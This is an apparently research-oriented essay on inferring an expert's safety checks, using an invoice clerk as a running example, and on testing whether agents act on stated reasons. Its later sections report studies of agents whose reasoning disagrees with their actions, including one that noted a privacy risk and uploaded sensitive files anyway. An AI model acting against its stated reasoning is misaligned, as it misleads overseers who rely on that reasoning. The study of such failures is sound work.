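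*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens. Common training methods make a learner keep trying every action occasionally, so it eventually reaches every situation it can. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then forbids every situation the expert didn't visit, including safe ones.

They address this by combining tasks that have different rewards but the same constraints. The clerk opens the refunds page when she issues refunds, so a shared constraint can't forbid opening it. Deleting would be the quickest way to fix a duplicate invoice, a mistaken refund or an outdated supplier record, but she never deletes anything in these tasks. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, a 2018 paper, had already posed the problem of finding a constraint shared across tasks, but Kim and colleagues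 wanted a method that would work with neural networks and ordinary reinforcement learning.

For each task, a learner looks for the highest-reward behavior that the current constraint allows. The method then chooses a new constraint that penalizes the learners as much as possible compared with the experts, averaged over all tasks. These two steps repeat.

In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line from a single task, provided that the researchers specified which measurement the limit depended on. They then put the robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty, and gave it ten tasks with different routes. A constraint learned from one task included extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either. One constraint trained on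 all ten tasks together came close to the real maze.

The experts in these experiments were programs trained with the true constraint, so they had no habits. But people avoid some quick routes because they don't know about them. If the clerk has never learned the keyboard shortcut for saving, she will avoid it in every task, and a method that combines tasks will infer that the shortcut is forbidden. This ban would slow the agent only slightly, but it would look as well supported as the ban on deleting. The method also needs a reward for each task. If the company's reward measures clicks while the clerk cares about neat records, some of the inferred constraints will reflect only that difference.

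### What work in 2025 and 2026 adds

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) question what these methods recover. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, they give the example of driving through a forest. The real constraint is not to hit a tree. But a careful driver also never gets so close to a tree, at such a speed, that braking can't prevent a crash, so her recordings don't show which of these situations is the actual failure. The researchers prove that, under idealized conditions, the inferred constraint covers every situation in which failure is inevitable.

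The inferred limit therefore depends on the system used in the recordings. Suppose the clerk's bank lets her cancel payments until 5 p.m., so she approves them in the morning and checks account numbers after lunch. A bad payment becomes inevitable only at 5 p.m., so a method that learned from her recordings would correctly allow approval before checking. If the company switched to instant payments, an agent following the same constraint could pay fraudsters before checking their account numbers. Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring learned constraints unchanged between systems that behave differently.

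*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that infers constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Many earlier methods learn by exploring, which can involve breaking the constraint, and the main earlier method that didn't explore still needed recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. The new method learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to actions, then uses this model to generate behavior close to the expert's that would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed up that reward, the method treats the generated behavior as evidence of what is off limits. In simulated robot control, this gave safer results with less data than earlier methods of the same kind.

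This is appealing for payments because nobody would have to lose money to produce training data. But it may not work for buttons. If a robot has moved its arm ten centimeters, a model can predict fairly well what moving it eleven would do, whereas recordings in which nobody presses "Delete" contain no information about what the button does.

Two other papers are relevant to overcaution. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score actions on both expected reward and estimated safety, so the learner doesn't have to avoid everything unfamiliar. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The company could similarly ask the clerk to merge two copies of a supplier's record,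 a task where deleting one would again be quickest.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, treating each piece of text that a model writes as an action. It argues that ordinary human language already reflects safety constraints. Inferring a clerk's rules from her clicks would still require further work.

### Why an expert would look at all

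A check can be written as a constraint, such as "never approve a payment without first opening the supplier's record". Constraint inference could well find this rule, because experts open the record even though skipping it would save clicks. But an agent could obey the rule and still approve the payment regardless of what the record showed.

However, most of these methods assume the expert already knows everything relevant. If the clerk already knew whether an invoice was genuine, she would learn nothing by opening the record and would waste her time. A model with this assumption can explain her opening it only as a mistake, a rule she is following, or something she enjoys.

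Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, drop the assumption. In their model, the expert assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule after each observation. An action can then be worth taking because of what it reveals. Suppose 1 invoice in 200 is fraudulent, comparing account numbers catches 90% of the frauds, and genuine invoices always match. If the numbers match, the clerk's estimate of the chance of fraud should fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000. She then pays with much more confidence, even though she clicks the same button she would have clicked without checking.

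A standard test case works the same way. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Each listen deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average. After one listen, opening the better door still loses 6.5 points on average, but if a second listen agrees with the first, opening that door gains about 6.7. A sensible player therefore listens at least twice before opening a door.

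Choi and Kim adapt Ng and Russell's method to account for the expert's beliefs at each point. In the tiger problem, they recover a reward that leads to exactly the right listening and opening, even though its prize is worth 5.68 points instead of 10. So watching someone listen doesn't show how much she values the prize. They also describe a reward that is numerically closer to the true one but gives 3.05 points for listening, which leads to different behavior that scores about half as much.

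Accounting for the expert's beliefs makes it possible to explain a check, but doesn't guarantee an explanation. In another of their problems, a traveler must reach heaven and avoid hell without knowing which is which, but can find out by visiting a priest first. The true reward depends only on arriving in heaven or hell. In one experiment, the method inferred a reward for every step along the expert's path, including the steps to the priest. These rewards reproduced the expert's behavior perfectly, but if the priest had moved, a traveler following them would presumably still have gone to the old spot. In later experiments, two of their three methods did as well as the expert on this problem with every set of reward features the researchers supplied.

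Their approach also requires a record of what the expert observed and the probability of each observation in each situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) removes the need for those probabilities in problems where someone gathers evidence and decides when to stop. Checking an invoice could be such a problem.

The expert also has to be uncertain during the recording. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) discusses a known problem with copying an expert who has access to everything, which is that the learner may need to gather information the expert already has. A clerk who demonstrates with a made-up supplier doesn't need to gather information either, because she already knows the invoice is harmless.

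### What the bank-details check is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that an invoice is fraudulent, $d$ the chance that the check catches the fraud, $L$ the loss if the company pays, and $c$ the cost of checking. A rational clerk checks when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

With a fraud rate of 0.005, a detection rate of 0.9 and a loss of 20,000 euros, the check saves an average of 90 euros per invoice. At 20 seconds per check and 30 euros an hour for her time, each check costs about 17 cents. This leaves out the time she spends phoning suppliers who really have changed banks, but those calls would have to be very common to matter.

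The fraud rate here is high. If frauds were as rare and as small as in the earlier example, the check would still save 3.60 dollars per invoice, far more than it costs.

An observer who sees her check can infer that, if she is rational, the expected saving is more than 17 cents. With the same fraud and detection rates, any loss above about 37 euros would justify the check, so the observer can't tell whether she is worried about losing 40 euros or 20,000.

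The observer also cannot tell what she is worried about, because the supplier's record might show several things, any of which could justify opening it. These figures are invented and assume that she notices each problem 90% of the time.

| What she might be looking for | Chance per invoice | Loss if she misses it | Average saving | What to do if she finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed account number | 0.5% | 20,000 euros | 90 euros | Hold the payment and phone the supplier |
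| A note about a dispute | 1% | 500 euros | 4.50 euros | Wait until the dispute is settled |
| A discount for paying early | 10% | 20 euros | 1.80 euros | Pay today |

In all three cases, she opens the record and, on an ordinary day, approves the payment. The difference matters (see the last column) because an agent that thought she was looking for discounts might see a changed account number and pay immediately.

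The largest saving isn't necessarily the real reason either. The clerk may never have thought about fraud and may only be looking for discounts.

Recordings are more informative when the clerk sometimes skips the check, because the cases she skips show roughly where checking stops being worth the effort. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) infers what a person cares about from such decisions about which information to acquire and when to stop. If the clerk opened the record only for invoices above about 40 euros, she might be worried about losing the whole amount to fraud. If she opened it only for suppliers that offer discounts, fraud would be an unlikely reason. But if she checks every invoice, as a careful clerk should, the recordings don't provide this evidence.

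### Checks that leave no click

If the accounting program showed both account numbers on the invoice page, the clerk could compare them without clicking. The action trace would then contain no extra step to explain, so none of the methods above could infer the check from it.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) tries to detect when a recording lacks something the expert saw. In its example, doctors choose between two treatments according to a patient's blood pressure, which is low a quarter of the time. If the data doesn't include blood pressure, ordinary reward inference may imply that one treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions were poor, even though the doctors may have been right every time.

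Benac and colleagues' method first fits a reward to the recorded data as closely as it can. Then, for each recorded case, it calculates the smallest adjustment to that reward that would make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. A large adjustment suggests that important information is missing, and the pattern of adjustments can show where. They tested the method on simulated navigation and cancer treatment and on real intensive care data. They don't claim to recover the missing information.

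If the clerk held two payments out of 400 and the trace contained no account numbers, the method might flag the approval step, and someone could ask what was different about those two invoices. But the method relies on her acting differently in cases that look the same in the trace. If she approved every payment because every account number matched, her behavior would be perfectly predictable and the method would find nothing missing.

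### Following the expert's eyes

An eye tracker can detect a check on an ordinary invoice. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that a clerk who compares account numbers looks back and forth between them in 90% of recordings, while a clerk who opens the record from habit does so in 5%. If both explanations seem equally likely at first, one recording of this eye movement raises the probability of a comparison to about 95%. Another recording of the clicks alone would leave it at 50%, because both explanations predict the same clicks.

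Researchers have mostly used gaze to improve an agent's performance, not to identify a person's reasons. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues recorded about 70 minutes of simulated driving by seven people. They trained a driving model so that blurring what a driver had looked at changed the model's decision more than blurring the rest of the scene. They report that it drove better than the original model. They describe gaze as a noisy approximation of what causes a driver's decisions.

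*GABRIL* uses more data, with 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. It turns each person's gaze into a map of the screen that is brightest where they looked. The map also includes their gaze from nearby moments, because people remember what they saw a moment ago and often look at things shortly before they matter. Training combines behavior cloning with a penalty for differences between the map and the parts of the image that most activate the network. The agent doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

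The table shows the average improvement over plain behavior cloning. In the games with a misleading cue, the screen displayed the player's previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

| Test | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 13.0% |
| Atari games with a misleading cue | 27.1% |
| Driving on familiar routes | 8.2% |
| Driving on new routes | 8.5% |

The paper's headline figures of 179% and 76% are much larger because they compare this improvement with the next best method's. Gaze seems to help most when the screen contains something misleading. On the normal games, a method that doesn't use gaze improved the average score by the same 13.0%. On a few games, the gaze-trained agent did slightly worse than plain behavior cloning.

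Office work differs from these tests in ways that probably matter. A player who looks at an enemy ship is reacting to its position, and the right response follows almost immediately. The clerk reads two long numbers, perhaps on different pages, and must remember one while looking at the other. *GABRIL* also isn't designed to prevent shortcuts based on earlier steps, such as predicting an action from the one before it. An agent that approves a payment because it has just opened the supplier's record is using that kind of shortcut.

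Text is also small enough for eye-tracking errors to matter. In *GABRIL*'s setup, players sat 65 centimeters from the screen. A one-degree error at that distance shifts the recorded gaze by about 1.1 centimeters, enough to confuse an account number with the due date on the line below. A gaze map also shows where she looked but not whether she was comparing the numbers or only resting her eyes there. Repeated movement between the two numbers is better evidence of comparison than time spent on either one, so the recording needs to preserve the order of her glances.

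Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists gaze among the data its skill recorder captures. A company without an eye tracker could get similar evidence from a practice copy of the program that hides each account number until the clerk clicks on it. The action trace would then record each look as a click. The extra clicks might discourage her from looking. Hiding the number could also suggest to her that it is important, so this would work best if the program hid the due date, the amount and the address in the same way.

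## Testing whether a recovered reason is right

Suppose the clerk has said that she opens the supplier's record to compare account numbers, and the skill file now gives this reason. She may actually open the record for some other purpose, or the agent may ignore the file. Either problem can occur without the other. The agent may still pay every invoice even if the file gives her real reason. If the reason is wrong but the agent follows it, the agent may be safer than she is.

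Testing the clerk's reason takes a sandbox, meaning a practice copy of the accounting program where mistakes cost nothing.

### Leaving the step out

The simplest experiment is to leave out the step and see whether the result changes. Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a careful way to do this in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where an agent pays refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock levels. In many tasks, the right action depends on one fact that is easy to miss, such as a change to promised delivery dates because of a strike, announced in a memo with a dull title.

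Their software takes a recorded run, restores the exact state before one step, and carries out a different action there. The same agent then finishes the task by itself, five times. It might have done better on a second try anyway, so five more runs start from the same point with the original action. If $Y_j$ is 1 when run $j$ ends correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of replacing action $a$ with $a'$ is

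$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a)$$

Canale and Soulis use this calculation to score repairs of failed runs. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models suggested replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The calculation would also work for a successful run. For the clerk's visit to the supplier's record, $a'$ would be approving the payment straight away.

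On an ordinary invoice, the effect would be zero, because the payment goes through either way. Sorting the list, reloading the page and saving the PDF would also have no effect, so the test would mark four of the five steps as useless. That is right for sorting, and for reloading if the sandbox runs the same version of the software as the office. It is wrong for the other two steps, because the sandbox doesn't include an auditor who wants the PDF next year or anyone attempting fraud.

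The result also depends on who finishes the run. Suppose the invoice has a changed account number, but the agent that takes over has learned to approve whatever the record shows. It will pay the fraudster whether or not the page is opened, so the effect is again zero. Opening the page helps only if whoever finishes the run compares the numbers, so either the clerk or an agent that reliably compares them should finish these runs.

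Even a large effect wouldn't show why she opened the record. Canale and Soulis point out that an action can repair a run without being the original cause of the failure. Similarly, opening the record could prevent a fraud even if she opened it only to look for a discount and happened to notice the number.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the company leaves out the step in $n$ ordinary runs and sees no harm. If each run has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So $n$ clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided $n$ is above 30.

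Fifty clean runs rule out only harm rates above 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 200 takes about 600 clean runs. In the earlier example, 1 invoice in 200 had a different account number, but only one in ten of those was a fraud, so the harm rate was 1 in 2,000. Ruling that out would take about 6,000 clean runs.

Even six thousand clean runs wouldn't justify dropping the check. If a fraud costs $8,000 and the check takes 17 cents of the clerk's time, the check is worth keeping whenever it prevents more than one fraud in about 48,000 payments. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 144,000 clean runs on invoices drawn at random from the company's real ones, with someone marking every payment to a fraudster as a failure. Clean runs in a sandbox that contains only made-up invoices with matching numbers wouldn't show how often the check prevents fraud, no matter how many there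 were.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. After 50 clean runs, the company might multiply 6% by $8,000 and conclude that skipping the step costs $480 per invoice, which would justify nearly any precaution, including useless ones. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what people already know. If the company's past experience amounts to one fraud in 2,000 payments, 50 clean runs move the estimate only to about 1 in 2,050, so the company has learned almost nothing from the experiment.

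### Staging a changed account number

The company can avoid the wait by giving the clerk a practice invoice with a changed account number and watching what she does. Suppose a clerk who compares the numbers would hold such a payment 90% of the time, and one who opens the record from habit would hold it 2% of the time. If both explanations seem equally likely beforehand, the probability that she compares the numbers rises to about 98% if she holds the payment and falls to about 9% if she pays. Either result is more informative than hundreds of ordinary recordings.

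Watching her also avoids relying on her guess about what she would do. It produces the missing instruction for the exception case too, but only if someone notes what she does away from the screen, because the action trace won't include the phone call or where she gets the number.

The practice invoice should be a copy of a genuine one with only the account number changed, because she might otherwise stop at a misspelled name or an odd amount. It should arrive among ordinary invoices, since she will probably check more carefully if she knows which one is the test. She may still be more careful than usual throughout the session, so if she holds the payment, that is better evidence that she knows how to do the check than that she does it on a busy Friday.

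If she pays the practice invoice, the company may have no one checking bank details, and finding that out is more urgent than learning the reason for a click.

In robotics, Pfrommer and colleagues use a similar idea. They vary the starting state of each demonstration and use the expert's behavior to work out which inputs the learner should ignore, without questioning the expert or knowing the reward. The method keeps an input when it is unclear whether to ignore it, and more varied starting states let it discard more misleading inputs. In two simple simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as a policy whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

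Staging needs far fewer runs than deletion, but it covers only dangers that someone has thought of. If the clerk also checks the record for a note that the supplier has gone bankrupt, a practice invoice with a changed account number won't reveal that reason. Interviews about past incidents are a good source of ideas for practice invoices. Six hundred ordinary runs could in principle turn up a danger nobody had imagined, though someone would still have to recognize the harm.

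### Predicting what she will do

A correct reason should also predict the clerk's decisions in cases nobody used to find it. The company should write down the predictions before looking at those decisions, because almost any decision can seem to fit a reason afterwards. The useful cases are those where the candidate reasons predict different decisions.

| Practice invoice | If she compares account numbers | If she looks for discounts | If she acts from habit |
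|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Opens the record, pays | Opens the record, pays | Opens the record, pays |
| Changed account number | Holds the payment | Pays | Pays |
| Discount for paying a month early | Pays on the usual date | Pays today | Pays on the usual date |
| Invoice page already shows the stored account number | Skips the record | Opens the record | Opens the record |

If she holds the second invoice and pays the third one early, she probably has both reasons. The fourth case helps identify a clerk who notices a wrong number only while looking for something else. But a clerk who does compare the numbers may keep opening the record out of habit for weeks after she no longer needs to.

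Old recordings sometimes already contain cases that can test a proposed reason, so nobody has to stage them. If the clerk saves the PDFs because an auditor asked her to, she should save one for every invoice. If she saves only those from the departments that her former colleague handled, she more likely began saving them to email to that colleague.

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the expert's stated reason should also predict her decisions better than a reason guessed by someone who knows about invoices but has never met her. If the guess does equally well, her explanation may still be true, but the test hasn't shown that she had any special knowledge of her own reasons.

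### Comparing a second clerk

Comparing two experts and keeping only the steps they share could preserve a needless step or drop a necessary one. Both clerks may open the supplier's record because the same person trained them years ago, when the due date was there. If only one of them opens it, she may be the only one who pays overseas suppliers or who has ever been deceived by a fraudster. A majority vote among five clerks would also drop the check if three of them neglected it.

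It is better to compare the two clerks on the same practice invoices. If the second clerk never opens the record but still holds the payment with the changed account number, she must be getting the information elsewhere, perhaps from a bank warning that the name and number don't match. The agent then needs to check the account number, but not necessarily by opening the record. If the clerk pays the fraudster, she had avoided this mistake only by luck, and her earlier recordings are no evidence that the step is unnecessary.

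Some steps, such as sorting, don't change the result on any practice invoice. When clerks disagree about such a step, that is reasonable evidence that either way will do.

### Training many policies and choosing between them

Software can run some of these tests itself. De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy for causal confusion that describes each situation by $n$ features, any of which may have influenced the expert. That gives $2^n$ possible sets of causes, which they call causal graphs. For the clerk, four features might be the amount, the supplier, whether the account numbers match and whether she has just opened the supplier's record, which makes 16 graphs.

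Training a separate policy for each graph would be slow, so they train one network to stand in for all of them. For each training example, the program picks a random graph $G$, written as a list of ones and zeros, and hides the features marked zero. The network receives the remaining features along with the list:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $X$ is the list of features, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item, and $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. After training, changing $G$ gives a different policy. Several of these policies may fit the recordings equally well, so the procedure chooses between them in one of two ways.

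- **By running them.** The program picks a graph, lets its policy do the whole task, and records the total reward. From these results it estimates how much each feature helps or hurts, and then tries promising graphs more often.
- **By asking the expert.** The program collects situations by running a mixture of the policies and finds those where they disagree most. The expert says what to do there, and the program keeps the graph whose policy agrees with her best.

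Running policies and asking the expert both found the true causes in two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and making a one-legged robot hop. Running policies took tens of attempts, while a rival imitation method needed about 1,500 to do as well on the hopping task. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that has the expert label the situations the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to get similar rewards.

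Running policies removed the harm done by the misleading cue in two of the three Atari games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert didn't help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for a good score.

They also checked whether they could identify the causes from the recordings alone. In the car task, a standard statistical test implied that none of the features influenced the expert, because each feature was almost fully predictable from the previous situation and action, so they needed some kind of experiment.

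The procedure assumes the features are separate, so each one either matters or doesn't. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the car's features together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when they ran policies, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* argues that the features don't need to be separate. It proves that the expert's decision rule is identifiable even if the features influence one another, and uses the same train-then-test approach on a simulated two-armed robot. This proof covers only what is identifiable in principle, so it doesn't rule out the practical loss de Haan and colleagues measured.

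The other assumption is that either a reward can be measured or an expert will answer questions. The experts in the experiments were trained programs, which can be queried any number of times.

For the clerk, one policy might approve an invoice when the account numbers match, and another when she has just opened the record. The two should give different decisions when an account number has changed, so the program should query that case. But it can only do so if such an invoice arrives while the policies are running. Even the first policy may approve a mismatch, because a network trained only on matching numbers has never learned what to do with one. If the program uses a reward instead, the reward has to include the cost of paying the wrong account, and the company would still need to stage a fraudulent invoice.

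### Do agents do what their reasoning says?

Once the company trusts the reason, it has to find out whether the agent uses it. It could read the reasoning that many agents write before each action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested how well such reasoning matches the action in phone-operating agents. They used a separate model to infer the implied action from the reasoning and the screen, then compared both that action and the agent's actual action with the correct one.

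In 14 of 18 combinations of agent and dataset, agents more often reasoned correctly and then took the wrong action than the reverse. Larger models did better, but in tests of one family of agents, even the 72-billion-parameter version made this error on more than 10% of steps. In the other four combinations, agents more often took the correct action after reasoning that supported a different one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts learned in training, which would be a serious concern for an agent trained on the clerk's recordings.

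These rates are approximate. The model that judged the reasoning could see the screen, so it may have worked out the right action itself when the reasoning was vague. Some of the wrong actions may also be clicks that just missed their target.

*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of computer-use agents, describes a more troubling case. An agent running on GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that uploading sensitive files to a public space was a privacy problem, and then started the upload. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a payment agent could fail the same way by writing that the account numbers differ and then clicking "Approve payment".

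Staged exceptions can also be used to test agents. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, altered phone screens or instructions so that the usual next step no longer made sense, for example by covering part of the screen. The right response was to go back, clear the obstruction or stop. Five existing models chose correctly in 4% to 27% of these cases. The group trained one of the models on similar cases, then rewarded it for correct actions and for acting in line with its reasoning, which raised its score from 14% to 80%.

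Nearly all of that gain came from practice with traps. The same training without traps reached only 17%, while leaving out the consistency reward lowered the final score by less than two points. The skill carried over only partly between datasets. Success on traps rose from 17% to 52% in one direction and from 8% to 77% in the other, but success on ordinary steps fell in both cases. An agent that learns to stop may stop too often, so the company should count the ordinary invoices that the agent wrongly holds as well as the fraudulent ones it pays.

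A model that can explain a mistake won't necessarily prevent it. Canale and Soulis had models diagnose failures afterwards and also watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the weakest of five live supervisors.

### Changing the reason to see if the action changes

Reasoning can match an action without having caused it, so a more direct test is to change the reasoning and see what the agent does. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general procedure that replaces one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the outcomes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives an example for a driving model, where overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

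Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a clean version of this test. Their agents worked in a small text-based file system and had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning from the other history, even though its input still showed that the file was locked.

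So the written reasoning drove the action more than the facts did. Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair, which suggests that the agent was following the plan in its reasoning, not the facts listed there. An accurate table of which files were locked helped much less than reasoning did. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. That fell to 32% with the table and 6% with its own reasoning. If this holds for skill files, "if the account numbers differ, don't approve the payment" may work better than "the account numbers should match".

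However, when the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small, and neither was operating a screen.

Tests that edit an agent's reasoning need controls, because any added text can change its action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning that recommended its second-choice action. This worked less often the more confident the agent was, but a neutral sentence also changed the preferred action 9.6% of the time. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) controls for this by using edits that imply a specific new answer and counting a success only if the model switches to that answer. *RFEval* (2026) also requires the reasoning and the answer to agree both before and after the change.

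An agent shouldn't always follow the reasoning it receives, either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, gave a model plausible but wrong reasons for choosing the worse of two actions in a text-based household simulation. The original model followed them in 82% of 400 cases. After training to tell expert actions from alternatives, it followed them in 28%. This helps when the reasons are wrong, but it could also lead an agent to ignore a correct reason that looks odd, such as the clerk's explanation for the reload. Removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy only from 86.5% to 80.75%, so most of its choices didn't depend on writing a reason first.

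None of these studies changed a reason that came from a human expert, but a company could do so with the clerk's skill file. It would make four versions of the entry for the supplier's record:

1. The clerk's reason, with the instruction to hold the payment if the numbers differ.
2. A different reason, such as looking for an early-payment discount.
3. Neutral text of the same length.
4. Only "open the supplier's record".

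The agent would then process the same practice invoices several times with each version. Some of the invoices would have changed account numbers, and some would have discounts. This is a harder test than *WORK2SKILL*'s altered tasks, which changed details such as a destination or a date. If the agent holds the invoices with changed account numbers only when it has the first version, it is acting on the clerk's reason. If it pays them with all four versions, the reason has no effect.

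It might also hold them with all four, because models' training data includes a lot about invoice fraud. That would be good for the company, but it wouldn't show that the agent uses the file. To find out whether it does, the company should repeat the test with a rule the agent couldn't guess, such as holding payments to one supplier until the warehouse confirms the delivery.
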